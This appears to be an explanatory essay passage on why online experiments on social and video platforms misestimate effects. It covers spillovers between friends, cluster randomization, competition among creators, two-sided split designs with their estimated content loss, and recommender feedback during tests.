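*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a similar link between value and return visits. In its model, people visit more often when the content's value to them exceeds a threshold, but they lose interest if they consume too much at once. A platform could therefore gain visits in the long run by suggesting a break. This gives a company a selfish reason to help users stop, but only those who would otherwise lose interest.

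### What happens between users

Even a ten-year test would miss some effects if it assigned people to versions individually. Suppose version B of a messaging app prompts people to send more photos. Many of the photos go to friends who have version A, and those friends reply more. Activity rises in both groups, so the test underestimates version B's effect.

Facebook's group of users without ads comes from a permanent holdout, which Collis and colleagues say exists to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes. But members of a holdout still read posts by people outside it, so if a new ranking formula leads those people to write angrier posts, members of the holdout see them too.

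One solution is to assign whole clusters of friends to the same version. This makes the test less precise, because friends resemble each other and 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 strangers. By a standard formula, a test with clusters of m people needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many users, where ρ measures how alike the people in a cluster are. With 1,000 people per cluster and ρ = 0.01, a test needs about 11 times as many users, so the news site's headline test would need about 2.1 million per version instead of 190,000.

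Creators pose a different problem because they compete for the same viewers. Suppose 20 new creators on a video app each get 50 hours of viewing a week. In a test, the app boosts ten of them, and each boosted creator takes 10 hours a week from one of the others. The boosted creators now get 60 hours each and the others 40, so the test shows a 50% gain. But if the app boosts all 20, they compete on equal terms again and each gets 50 hours.

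Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, describe the usual remedy of splitting creators and viewers together. Viewers in each group see videos only from creators in the same group, so each group becomes a small separate platform. Google, LinkedIn and others use versions of this design. The short-video service Kwai used one to test a system that picks 200 viewers for each newly uploaded video. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) says the test's main measure was the number of creators active each day, with viewers' satisfaction metrics as guardrails.

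But a small separate platform offers viewers less to watch. Shen and colleagues, who work at Snap, measured the effect of this by running the design with no treatment. They gave 10% of viewers access to either 70% or 10% of creators. With the smaller selection, people spent 12.3% less time on videos from new creators they had no connection to, and finished 19.0% fewer stories. In a test with only 2% of creators and viewers, viewing time for this new content fell by 29.8%. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but these tests are mostly about new content.

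We might expect the cost to disappear on a very large platform, where even 2% of the videos is a lot. Shen and colleagues show that this depends on how rare outstanding matches are. Let n be the number of videos that might suit a viewer and p the share that remains after the split. If the viewer watches the best available match, the expected loss is about

ln(1/p) / (ln n + 0.577) if outstanding matches are very rare (an exponential distribution)

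1 − p^(1/α) if they are less rare (a power law, where a smaller α makes them more common)

With p = 0.1, the first formula gives a loss of 31% for a thousand videos and 16% for a million. The second, with α = 10, gives 21% for both because it doesn't depend on n. Shen and colleagues' data are consistent with the second case, though they note that such distributions are hard to tell apart.

Both groups lose the same share of videos, so the comparison between them is fair, but the test takes place on a platform with fewer videos than the one the company would launch on. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating the loss beforehand and using larger groups, or a different design if the loss would be too great, but larger groups leave less room for other tests.

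The ranking algorithm can also change during a test. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied an intervention that promoted certain content on a short-video platform. It raised late-night use by 14.75%, and the effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. They argue that the recommender began to show more of the promoted content because users' responses revealed strong demand for it. If the same recommender learns from both the treatment and control groups and serves both, some of that change can reach the control group.

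To find out whether a ranking formula makes authors write more outraged posts, a platform would have to split its users into isolated groups, each with its own authors and readers, then wait for the authors to learn what their new audience rewards. Shen and colleagues' split comes closest, but it works for videos from strangers. On a network built on friends and followers, the same split would hide many of the accounts people had chosen to see.
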